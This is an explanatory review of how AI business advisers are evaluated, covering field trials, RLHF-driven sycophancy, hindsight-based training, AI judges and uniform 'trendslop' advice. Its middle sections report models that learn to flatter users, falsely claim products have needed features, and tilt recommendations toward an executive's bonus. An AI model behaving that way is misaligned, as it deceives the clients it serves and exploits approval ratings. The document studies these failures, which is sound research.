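Several later trials may provide better evidence on firms' results. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (AEA RCT Registry) describes a trial that will examine how 600 unregistered firms perform and whether they register. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial in Kampala of a customised LLM meant to help entrepreneurs understand their customers and increase demand. The trial includes several rounds of surveys after the entrepreneurs receive the tool.

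A trial of voice-based training and generative AI for self-employed people in Tanzania began in November 2025 and is due to end in December 2026, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026). Innovations for Poverty Action describes what appears to be the same trial, with 1,200 business owners. All three trials concern small businesses in poorer countries, so we will learn little from them about large companies.

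An experiment with faster-growing firms found large gains, but it tested advice about using AI rather than advice given by AI. As Nielsen explains in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning studied 515 start-ups in an accelerator, a three-month support programme for young companies. Some of the start-ups learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the control group and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Start-up revenues are so uneven, however, that a few very successful firms could account for much of the difference.

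### Testing a model that is soon out of date

GPT-4 was new when the Kenyan trial began. By the time the paper appeared in *Management Science* in 2026, the model was three years old and developers had released much more capable ones.

The size of the effect is the result least likely to carry over to a new model. A better assistant might ask for the owner's accounts, notice that margins are thin and advise against a discount. It might also be more persuasive, so that more owners act on its mistakes. The split between strong and weak businesses should last longer if it comes from the owners' judgement, which a new model doesn't change. But the trial provides weaker evidence for this explanation than for the split itself.

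The lessons about measurement depend much less on which model was tested. Owners' profits rose by more than a quarter without the assistant, so a trial of any later model will need a control group to account for such growth. People who follow the advice will probably differ from those who don't, whatever system gives it. The theorem about research holds for any model, though the harm should shrink as AI advice becomes complete enough to replace what people would have found out for themselves.

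The comparison group also changes over time. In Kenya, 38% of the control group already used ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial, according to the appendix, so the trial partly compared one AI adviser with another. (The *MIT Sloan Management Review* article says that 80% of participants had never used a generative AI tool, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.) As more people use AI tools, control groups without them will become harder to find, and trials will increasingly measure the value of one assistant over whatever people already have.

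Researchers could let the assistant change during a trial and estimate the value of access to an up-to-date service. Buyers care about that value, but the estimate would average over several models and could not show which ones helped. Testing each model separately with the same precision would require many more firms. If researchers divided 640 owners equally among trials of four successive models, each estimate would have about twice the standard error of the original one.

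Researchers could run a cheaper check by sending the Kenyan owners' 4,810 messages to a new model. They could then count how often its replies recommend discounts or advertising, and how often they start with questions about costs. The old result is still a reasonable guide if the new model's advice is much the same, but a much weaker one if the advice has changed. In that case, only another trial can show whether owners would earn more by following it.

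## AI advisers judged by user approval

A field trial takes months, but a user can rate an AI system's answer with one click. Developers use these ratings to compare models and to train them, so user approval influences the advice that models give.

### From ratings to behaviour

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of answers people tend to pick. They then train the adviser to produce high-scoring answers more often.

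Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this process increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The standard reward model assumes that

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

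old probability × e^(β × r)

where β measures how hard the developers push the model towards high rewards.

Raters' mild preference for agreement can make a model almost certain to agree. Suppose a user describes a flawed plan that the model would endorse 30% of the time before this training. If raters prefer an endorsement to a correction 60% of the time, the endorsement's reward is higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of an endorsement by 1.5^β, so the model endorses the plan 39% of the time at β = 1, about 76% at β = 5 and about 96% at β = 10.

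Selecting the answers that raters prefer makes agreement with the user rarer if the raters prefer corrections. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

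So the rewards favoured the truth most of the time, but the questions had known answers. A rater seldom knows whether a ten-year plan is wrong, and so probably has less reason to prefer a correction. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. A client rating advice about its own plan is in that position.

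OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, using a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Before the launch, some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small test liked it, so OpenAI released the update. It had to start withdrawing the new version three days later.

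OpenAI had changed several things at once and believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The episode therefore doesn't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help if users later find out how the advice turned out.

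### Foresight and hindsight value

An adviser can earn a good rating without flattering anyone, by making the client too optimistic about what will happen. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain this by separating two ways of valuing advice. In simplified notation:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ p(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as strong or weak demand, and U(s) is how well the client does in that state, given its decision. Only the probabilities differ. The client assigns probability b(s) to that state after talking to the adviser, so the adviser can influence b(s). The probability p(s) comes from a source that the conversation cannot affect, such as real outcomes or a separate simulation.

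Suppose a furniture maker is considering a new market. Entering would earn €4 million if demand is strong and lose €2 million if it is weak, and the chance of strong demand is 30%. An honest adviser reports this and the firm stays out, so both values are zero. Another adviser convinces the firm that the chance is 70%, and it enters:

foresight value = 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = €2.2 million

hindsight value = 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 2 = −€0.2 million

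If a firm rates its AI adviser at the end of the meeting, advice that raises the firm's expectations easily gets the higher rating. Training on such ratings makes any wording that raises expectations more common, whether or not it is true, even if nobody intends to deceive.

A rating given after the outcome removes this incentive on average, but three times in ten demand turns out to be strong and the firm gives a good rating to the adviser that misled it. Hindsight value also differs from the value of the advice, which depends on what the client would have done without it. Clients are poor judges of that even when they know the outcome.

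### Training on simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with chatbots that advised customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the customer chose among three options, such as televisions, and had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot had a table of the options' features, some marked as unspecified. The customer saw at most the prices and had to ask about the rest.

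The researchers scored the customer's choice as follows:

- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product that did not meet the requirement scored −1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

If two televisions both had 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scored 1 and the more expensive one scored about 0.77. The researchers called this score true utility.

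The researchers trained two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The feedback used in training came from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, playing the customer, rather than from people. The simulated customer compared conversations with two chatbots and chose the one that had served it better, either right after the conversation or after learning whether the product it had bought met its requirement. In a check on ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, its preference matched the majority's every time.

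Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction steadily while true utility fell. With the main training method, Llama-2-7B ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 and a true utility of −0.71, on a scale from −1 to 1. For true utility to be that low, at least 71% of customers must have bought a product that lacked what they needed, which was worse for them than buying nothing. When trained on simulated outcomes, the same model had lower satisfaction (0.41) but higher true utility (0.18). Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern in the restaurant and course settings.

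Simulated outcomes didn't remove every incentive to mislead. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on outcomes presented the $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer learned that the purchase met the requirement but not that a cheaper model did too, so the feedback couldn't correct the omission. Companies also seldom see how other strategies would have turned out.

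Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to each talk to one of two versions of Llama-3-8B about a shopping decision. They rated the service, found out whether the product they had chosen met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and their choices determined the regret rate.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
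|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before participants learned the outcome, the two chatbots had nearly the same ratings, so an evaluator using only those ratings could not have distinguished the chatbots. Among users of the first chatbot, the early ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility. However, participants spent no real money and learned the outcome within minutes, while they still remembered the conversation clearly.

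Both models date from 2023 and 2024 and are tiny by current standards, and no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment on a newer or larger one. The closest study is a follow-up by mostly the same researchers, using the same trained models. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Llama-3-8B claimed that a product had a feature the customer had asked for. When the model's information did not specify whether the product had the feature, the model claimed that it did 20.9% of the time before training on immediate feedback and 84.5% afterwards. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

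The researchers also estimated the probability the model assigned to each claim being true. Training changed the model's claims much more than these probabilities, so it seems to have made the claims less faithful to the model's information, rather than making the model worse informed. The result for unspecified features matters most for strategy, because the decisive facts are often unknown when the client asks.

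These numbers are a poor guide to how often a current model would mislead a client, because a stronger model may be more truthful to begin with and developers now train on many signals besides approval. But the argument about foresight applies to models of any size, and a more capable adviser may also be better at raising a client's expectations.

### When the outcome is years away

An inaccurate simulator can still be useful for training, as long as its errors don't depend on what the adviser tells the client. The adviser then gains nothing by exaggerating, because it doesn't change the simulated result. To test this, Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training. True utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

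That test was easy, though, because the simulator had only to work out whether a television had 8K resolution, and a table contained the answer. There is no such table for demand in a new market in five years' time. Suppose the simulator in the furniture example puts the chance of strong demand at 50% instead of the true 30%. The simulated value of entering is then:

0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = €1 million

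Training would teach the adviser to recommend entry, which actually loses €0.2 million on average. Training would no longer reward overselling, but the adviser would learn the simulator's mistake and repeat it to every client.

Some evidence suggests that simulators do lean towards optimism. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. The simulator read part of a conversation and wrote the customer's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy. On average, the simulated messages were 0.09 steps closer to buying than the real ones for customers who eventually paid, and 0.40 steps closer for those who didn't. Among the non-payers, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance,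 compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones.

Even a perfect simulator would overestimate customers who later leave and underestimate those who later pay, because it can't predict with certainty who will pay. Some difference in error between the two groups is therefore expected, though Chen treats it as the main failure. The positive error in both groups is better evidence that the simulator was optimistic. When Chen added an instruction that customers might be uninterested or impatient, the average error fell to about a fifth, and the simulator started to underestimate the payers. A well-calibrated simulator would produce similar errors, so the instruction may have worked better than Chen concludes.

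Chen could measure the error only because the real customers had already answered. Nobody can correct a simulation of the next five years this way until they have passed, although a simulator's record on past decisions would give some idea of its bias.

Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight feedback approaches the ideal as the simulation shows the evaluator more of the future. If each year's results count for 90% as much as the previous year's, the years after the simulation ends could still account for up to 0.9ⁿ of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice, where n is the number of years simulated. That is 90% after one year, 59% after five and 35% after ten. These are worst cases, but a factory that loses money for four years and then pays for itself many times over comes close to the worst case.

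Simulated hindsight is therefore a promising way to stop training from rewarding advice that gives users false hope. It is much weaker evidence that a particular five-year plan is good, because that judgment depends entirely on whether the simulator is right.

### Why people approve of AI advice

Larger studies with newer models have since measured what people like about AI advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models on personal questions and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge personal conflicts, all chosen because the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

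The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those it endorsed became about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they were right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the system again.

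According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants rated both kinds of AI as equally objective, so they don't seem to have noticed the difference. A chief executive who asks whether a merger makes sense may likewise mistake agreement for an independent opinion.

Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions just after the conversation, not what later happened to their relationships. They also compared endorsement with disapproval without a neutral condition, so the study can't show how much of the effect comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Still, the more popular adviser left people less willing to repair a conflict, which is a reason to doubt approval as a measure of advice.

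*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with money at stake that found less effect on behaviour. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and said how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. One group first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another with a fellow participant, and a third with nobody.

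People rated the AI adviser as more rational and trustworthy than the human one, by 0.98 and 0.92 standard deviations. They also rated it as more sycophantic, which is consistent with the transcripts, where the AI affirmed the person's intentions in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Maier and colleagues consider the comparison with human advisers fairer than the one with Reddit, where people expect argument.

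Yet the average planned donation was £25.80 after advice from the AI, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The reported test implies a 95% interval for the AI's effect, compared with no advice, from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. The AI could have reduced planned donations by as much as a third without the study detecting it, but it clearly did not change behaviour in line with the gap in ratings. In the UK well-being trial, people reported following the AI's advice but ended up no better off.

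The human advisers were ordinary participants, not experts, and wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for the AI. The AI also gave more facts and explained its recommendations more often. These differences may explain why the two studies' findings seem to conflict on whether people prefer advice from AI. Cheng and colleagues showed people identical text with different labels, and people rated it higher when they thought a human had written it. Maier and colleagues let the content differ, and people preferred the AI's fuller answers. A high rating can thus reflect effort and clear explanation, which are real merits, without showing that the recommendation was better.

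When advisers did suggest an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisers' averaged £35.90. When the researchers asked the same AI model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Maier and colleagues conclude that the AI's advice moved towards the user's view during the conversation. If so, testing a model on a strategic question in isolation may not show what it will recommend to a director who has already chosen a plan.

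### Whose approval counts

Even an accurate rating may come from someone whose interests differ from the company's. Executives choose and rate the advisers, while the company bears the results. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) tested whether AI recommendations shift towards the interests of the person the system reports to.

Eight models from different developers received documents about a fictional company whose chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was either slightly above this target or $30,000 short of it. The models had to recommend how much to spend on a research programme or a marketing campaign, and cutting either would close the gap when the forecast fell short. All had instructions to be objective and consider long-term value. The main difference between versions of the test was whether the models reported to the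 chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting a further 8.1% of the project's budget, on average. Models that reported to the board recommended cutting a further 3.5%, and those that reported to the auditor recommended cutting a further 4.3%. No group showed this pattern for equipment spending, which did not affect the bonus.

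The evidence that reporting to the chief executive has a special effect is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The difference from the auditor group is 3.8 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.065 even in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. The difference from the board and auditor groups combined is clearer (p = 0.027, also one-sided). A follow-up with four models provides better evidence. All of them reported to the chief executive, and the extra cut was 12.2 percentage points when the bonus went to the chief executive and 4.2 when it went to another manager.

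The effect also varied a lot between models. Five of the eight recommended significantly larger cuts when their chief executive's bonus was at stake, while versions of OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude did not. All eight were well behind the best models by the time the paper appeared in November 2026. The study had no human comparison group, and a finance manager reporting to the chief executive might be swayed more by the bonus than any of the models were.

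This experiment cannot show that training on approval caused the shift, because no one rated the advice. But a rating could mislead, because a chief executive who keeps the bonus has good reason to be satisfied, and cancelling the research may not hurt the company for years.

When So and Imas told the models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation, the bonus's effect fell from 9.7 to 1.9 percentage points. Asking the models instead to identify any conflicts before answering reduced the effect by only about a quarter, and that reduction could be due to chance.

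A company can run the same kind of test on its own adviser before the outcome of a decision is known. It can submit the decision several times, change only who stands to gain, and compare the recommendations. If the recommendations differ, something other than the company's interest is influencing the advice. The test can't show which recommendation was right.

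## Expert panels, AI judges and checks on reasoning

Experts can grade a strategy years before its results appear. They may notice a missing cost or an unlikely assumption that a pleased client overlooks. Researchers have also started using LLMs as graders, because a model can read thousands of plans in a day. Both kinds of grade are opinions about the future, so their value as evidence depends on how well such opinions predict results.

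### Investors and models grade start-up plans

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) reports two early tests. One used ten applications to a European start-up accelerator, which had accepted five and rejected five. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, only the founders' description of the problem each start-up wanted to solve, and the model wrote the rest of the plan. They used an LLM to correct the founders' spelling and grammar, so that the model's plans would not get higher grades just for being better polished. Then 250 people with investing experience each graded ten plans without knowing who had written them.

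The model's plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, and the graders were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend them for the accelerator. The whole advantage came from comparisons with applications the accelerator had rejected, and the model's versions did no better than the five it had accepted.

Most grading exercises have no counterfactual, but this one compared each AI plan with what the founders had written for the same problem. The outcome was still a grade rather than a business result, and ten start-up problems are a small sample no matter how many investors review them.

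The other test used 138 plans from a business school's start-up competition, for which 137 investors had given 541 evaluations. An LLM scored the same plans on the same ten criteria. Its average scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the investors', so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the investors' scores. The correlation was highest for the financial section (0.57) and the team (0.46), and much lower for how innovative the idea was (0.21), whether customers needed the product (0.24) and the potential return on investment (0.25). The model therefore agreed with the investors least on some of the questions that matter most to a strategy.

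A correlation of 0.52 may be better than it looks, because experts also disagree with each other. Suppose any two judges' scores have a correlation of 0.3. A standard formula gives the reliability of the average of four judges:

4 × 0.3 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.63

Even a model that captured everything the judges had in common would then correlate with their average score at only √0.63, or about 0.79.

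### Averaging many AI judgements

In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) asked several LLMs which of two business models was more likely to succeed. The study used 60 business models written by AI and 60 that people had entered in a competition. The researchers also swapped the order of each pair to see whether the answer stayed the same.

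The AI judges often picked a different winner when the order of the options was reversed. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making* reports that the most consistent model, GPT-4 Turbo, picked the same winner in 80.9% of the AI-written pairs, while Claude 2 did so in 42.2% with one prompt. Among the competition entries, GPT-3.5 picked the same winner in only 29.9% of pairs. Random choice would give the same winner half the time, so the figures below 50% mean that the order of the options influenced the choice more than their content did.

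The researchers combined the judgements of many models, prompts and assumed roles, and the result correlated at about 0.67 with the experts' rankings in both sets. The combined AI judge also picked the experts' top business model in five of ten industries in one set and four of ten in the other. Random picks would match in one or two, since each industry had an average of six business models. Adding more judgements helped more than adding different kinds of judge.

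The models in both studies are long out of date, and their consistency rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The order-swapping check is still useful, because anyone can run it on a new model in minutes. Averaging has a more lasting limit, because it cancels only errors that differ from one judgement to the next, not those that all the judges share.

### A difference that AI judges missed

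Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, may have found such a shared error. They gave 148 teams of three students a 40-minute product-design task, with 15 minutes to look for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best ones, and 10 for a final review. They randomly gave teams access to an AI assistant while looking for ideas, while selecting them, throughout, or not at all. Four experts and a panel of ten LLMs then graded the proposals without knowing which teams had used AI.

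The experts and the AI judges both saw a benefit from AI, and their scores correlated at 0.61. But the experts rated teams that had the assistant early 0.59 standard deviations above teams that had it late (p = 0.019), while the AI judges put the difference at −0.08 (p = 0.77). The experts also found no clear benefit from late access compared with no AI, whereas the AI judges rated every group with access at least 0.58 standard deviations above the teams without it.

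Part of the reason was that late-access teams submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI. The experts took off 0.179 points for each extra proposal, and the AI judges only 0.063. Adjusting for the number of proposals reduced the disagreement between the panels from 0.66 to 0.55 standard deviations, so most of it had other causes. The AI judges' scores mostly didn't reflect the lower originality and fit that the experts saw in the late-access proposals. Leaving out the judges most closely related to the assistant made almost no difference.

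The experts may be wrong, since nobody built or sold the products. They agreed with each other only modestly, and their early-late difference is no longer significant at the 5% level under the strictest corrections for multiple tests. The AI panel's estimate is also imprecise, since its p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.6 to +0.5.

Even so, a company that relied on the AI judges would have concluded that the assistant helped and seen no reason to care about when its teams used it. An AI judge whose scores correlate highly with experts' overall may still miss the particular difference a buyer cares about. The buyer could test for this by adding a known flaw, such as a missing competitor, to some strategies that experts have already graded and checking whether the AI judge's scores fall.

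### Do expert scores predict results?

Agreement with experts is worth less than it seems even when the experts have some skill. If AI scores have a correlation of a with expert scores, and expert scores have a correlation of b with results, then the correlation between AI scores and results can be anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.52, as in the start-up competition, and an assumed b of 0.3, the correlation between the AI judge's scores and results could be anywhere from −0.66 to 0.97. The AI judge could be far better than the experts at predicting results, or it could be misleading. If its scores are related to results only through what they share with the experts' scores, the correlation is ab, or about 0.16.

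So researchers need to check scores against results directly. McKenzie and Sansone did this in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, for the Nigerian competition whose winners later overestimated how much their grants had helped. Twenty judges who knew Nigerian business scored the plans on ten criteria. They were instructed to identify the firms most likely to succeed, and they had training and a forum for difficult cases. The plans averaged 13,000 words, and judges spent 30 to 45 minutes on a typical one. Among the roughly 2,500 plans in the study, scores ranged from 2 to 91 out of 100.

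Among entrants who hadn't won, high scorers were no more likely than low scorers to be running a business three years later, and they had no more employees, sales or profit. All four relationships were slightly negative, but none was statistically significant. Among the winners, higher scores went with more employees, but high scorers had also received larger grants, and the relationship was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for grant size.

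The researchers also used several methods to try to predict which of the non-winners would have a business after three years, testing each method on firms they had held back.

| Basis for the prediction | Share predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The same prediction for every firm | 58.8% |
| Judges' scores | no better than 58.8% |
| A short test of abstract reasoning | 67.1% |
| Two simple models using economists' choice of variables | 63.9% and 67.1% |
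| Three machine learning methods | 60.2% to 66.2% |

The founder's score on a set of puzzles therefore predicted survival better than an expert's reading of the business plan. But even the best methods typically identified only a fifth of the firms that ended up in the top tenth for employment or profit.

An AI judge that matched these experts' scores exactly would have been useless for choosing between the firms. This is the most direct evidence that agreement with experts cannot substitute for results.

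McKenzie and Sansone's study may understate what judges can do, because the entrants had already passed an earlier round that removed about three-quarters of applicants. Judges may be better at rejecting hopeless plans than at ranking plausible ones. But the study found no sign that the lowest-scoring plans in its sample did worse. The judges didn't know the founders' age and sex, but statistical models without that information still did better than they did. The most likely explanation is that much of a new firm's success depends on things that nobody can read in a plan.

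Scores on some narrow questions predicted outcomes better than the overall score did. Among non-winners, the score for the founder's ability to manage predicted all four outcomes. Among winners, a score for job creation one standard deviation higher predicted 1.1 more workers. The judges' score for overall promise predicted no outcome well, and among winners it was negatively related to profit. With ten criteria, four outcomes and two groups, a few of these links could be due to chance, and the link for management ability didn't appear among winners. Still, the results are a reason to ask experts specific questions rather than ask for an overall grade.

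Experts have done somewhat better elsewhere. McKenzie and Sansone cite a competition in Ghana, run by Marcel Fafchamps and Christopher Woodruff, where judges' scores had some predictive power even after adjusting for survey data. Those firms had been in business for nine years on average, so the judges had a track record to assess. Some studies of start-ups in richer countries also found that experts' scores had some predictive power, although professional investors find it very hard to pick winners among the firms that pass their first screening. A panel assessing a large company's plan would usually have years of accounts to read, which should help, but the plan may take the company into a market where those accounts are of little use.

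Even accurate predictions of success would not measure the value of advice. In Nigeria, the scores did not predict which firms would do well. They also did not show which would gain most from help, since the effect of the grant after three years did not differ significantly between firms with high and low scores. A panel could get closer to measuring the value of advice by comparing the adviser's plan with one the client wrote beforehand, without knowing which is which.

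### The same advice for every company

Some faults in advice can be found without expert scores or known outcomes. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested whether models change their advice when the company changes. They ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*.

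Each model had to choose one side of a common business dilemma. There were seven of these:

- explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths
- centralise or decentralise
- plan for the short term or the long term
- compete or collaborate
- change radically or step by step
- offer something distinctive or a standard product at a low price
- automate jobs or use technology to help the people doing them

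The researchers varied the type of company, from start-ups to conglomerates, and the wording of the question. Most models kept choosing the same fashionable options, such as distinctive products, long-term plans and helping workers instead of replacing them. University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* notes one exception, the choice between exploring and exploiting, where ChatGPT leaned towards exploring and other models towards exploiting. Romasanta and colleagues say better prompts and richer context had a limited effect.

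This kind of test can reveal errors without showing which answers are wrong. Suppose a model recommends distinctive products to 95% of the companies in a test, but half of the companies should compete on price instead. At least 45% of them must have received the wrong recommendation. The evaluator needs to know how many companies should compete on price, but not which ones.

The conclusion depends on the share of companies for which distinctive products are the right choice. If it is 90%, a model that always recommends them is right 90% of the time. Giving every company the same advice can even be valuable if it corrects a common mistake, such as managers caring too much about the next quarter. But a client doesn't need a model to get such advice, and all its competitors may be getting it too.

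Advice that varies isn't necessarily good either. A model might change its answer because the company has a different name or the options appear in a different order. A fair test should therefore change both facts that ought to matter, such as production costs, and facts that ought not to. It should count how often the advice stays the same in the first case and how often it changes in the second. In their study, So and Imas made the second kind of change by altering only who would receive a bonus.

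There are good reasons not to treat the results as an error rate for real consulting conversations. Real advisers don't answer such questions in one word. They ask about costs and competitors first, and they may suggest a low-price product now and a premium one later. Also, if the description of the company doesn't settle the matter, always choosing what suits most companies is a sensible response.

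That doesn't refute the finding, however. When the models weren't forced to choose, they often recommended both options at once. Some combinations are sensible, but a firm that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive may become neither, and a recommendation to do everything is hard to prove wrong. A more realistic test would give the model full accounts, let it ask questions and make it divide a fixed budget. The evaluator could then see whether the model divided the budget differently when the facts changed.

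It is less clear why the models are so rigid. Romasanta and colleagues attribute this to the training text, in which words such as "augmentation" have pleasant associations. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a conceptual paper, also traces LLMs' strengths and weaknesses to how often patterns occur in that text. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, found evidence for a different cause. He gave models 20 business scenarios with two options each and tried to reverse their recommendations by changing the context. After alignment training, which adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty, Meta's Llama was substantially less able to change its recommendation. Because Park compared versions of the same model, alignment training is the likely cause. Many of his scenarios involved safety, honesty or personal autonomy, so the result may not extend to a choice between low prices and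 distinctive products.

Park also shows why a small change of context may have little visible effect. He measures how far a model's behaviour moves with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If a model normally recommends an option with probability p, bringing it to an even split requires a divergence of

½ × ln(1 ÷ (4p(1 − p)))

This is 0.51 when p is 90%, 1.61 when it is 99% and 2.76 when it is 99.9%. A model that gives the same answer ten times out of ten could have any of these probabilities, so an evaluator needs many repetitions and strong changes of context to tell a mild preference from a nearly fixed one. Context can reverse a recommendation. The self-published *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* reports one such reversal in GPT-4o, although a single case is weak evidence about how often this happens.

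### The case for grading the procedure

If neither a plan's grade nor a single result is a reliable guide, an evaluator can examine how the adviser reached the recommendation, including whether it considered alternatives, looked for contrary evidence and said what would have to be true for the plan to work. *MiniCorp* (2026), which simulates a company run by AI agents, scored one test by whether the agents took the right action, because eight weeks was too short for a correct repair to pay for itself.

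Checking an adviser's reasoning can reveal more about a recommendation than seeing whether it succeeded. Suppose half of an adviser's recommendations are sound, and that sound ones succeed 60% of the time and unsound ones 40%. After one success, the probability that the recommendation was sound rises only from 50% to 60%. Now suppose a check on the reasoning passes 80% of sound recommendations and 20% of unsound ones. A pass raises the probability from 50% to 80%, and the client learns this before spending any money. But nobody can know how good the check is without following some decisions to their results.

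Famous failures don't provide that evidence. Ivey Business Journal's *Why Making the Decisions the Right Way Is More Important* describes how the United States came to back the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Intelligence officials who favoured the plan filtered the information that reached President Kennedy, and its supporters kept out junior diplomats who might have exposed its weaknesses. These faults were real, but people study the decision because it went badly, and they look less hard for the same faults in decisions that went well.

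### Evidence that procedure affects results

Dean and Sharfman (1996), in *Does decision process matter?*, followed 52 strategic decisions in 24 companies. After adjusting for how favourable the business environment was and how well the company carried out the decision, they found that decisions were more successful when managers had gathered and analysed relevant information before choosing, and less successful when managers had pursued hidden agendas or used their power to get their way.

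This evidence is useful because the researchers looked at individual decisions instead of whole companies. But they did not randomize how managers decided, and capable managers may both analyse more and succeed more for other reasons. The sample of 52 decisions is also small. If the decisions were independent, an observed correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.53, but decisions from the same company are not fully independent.

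The answer also depends heavily on how researchers define success. Ohio State News' *Effective decision making tactics* describes a large database compiled by the management researcher Paul Nutt, who counted a decision as completely successful if the organisation adopted it and kept using it for two years. That definition includes bad strategies that nobody dares to cancel and leaves out pilot projects that the company sensibly stops.

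More analysis is not always a good sign. *Between “Paralysis by Analysis” and “Extinction by Instinct”*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that conflict and uncertainty lead people to produce more analysis, which sometimes has little effect on the decision. Extensive analysis may therefore mean only that the managers disagreed. In 1989, the organisation researcher Eisenhardt referred to her earlier study linking fast strategic decisions to better company performance. Speed may improve performance, or well-run companies may be able to decide faster.

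Randomized trials avoid this problem by changing the procedure. In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues worked with 116 Italian start-ups. All the founders received ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether their idea was feasible. A randomly chosen group also learned to set out why their idea should work, turn that theory into falsifiable claims, and test them rigorously, as scientists do. Over about a year, these founders' firms performed better than the others and were more likely to switch to a different idea.

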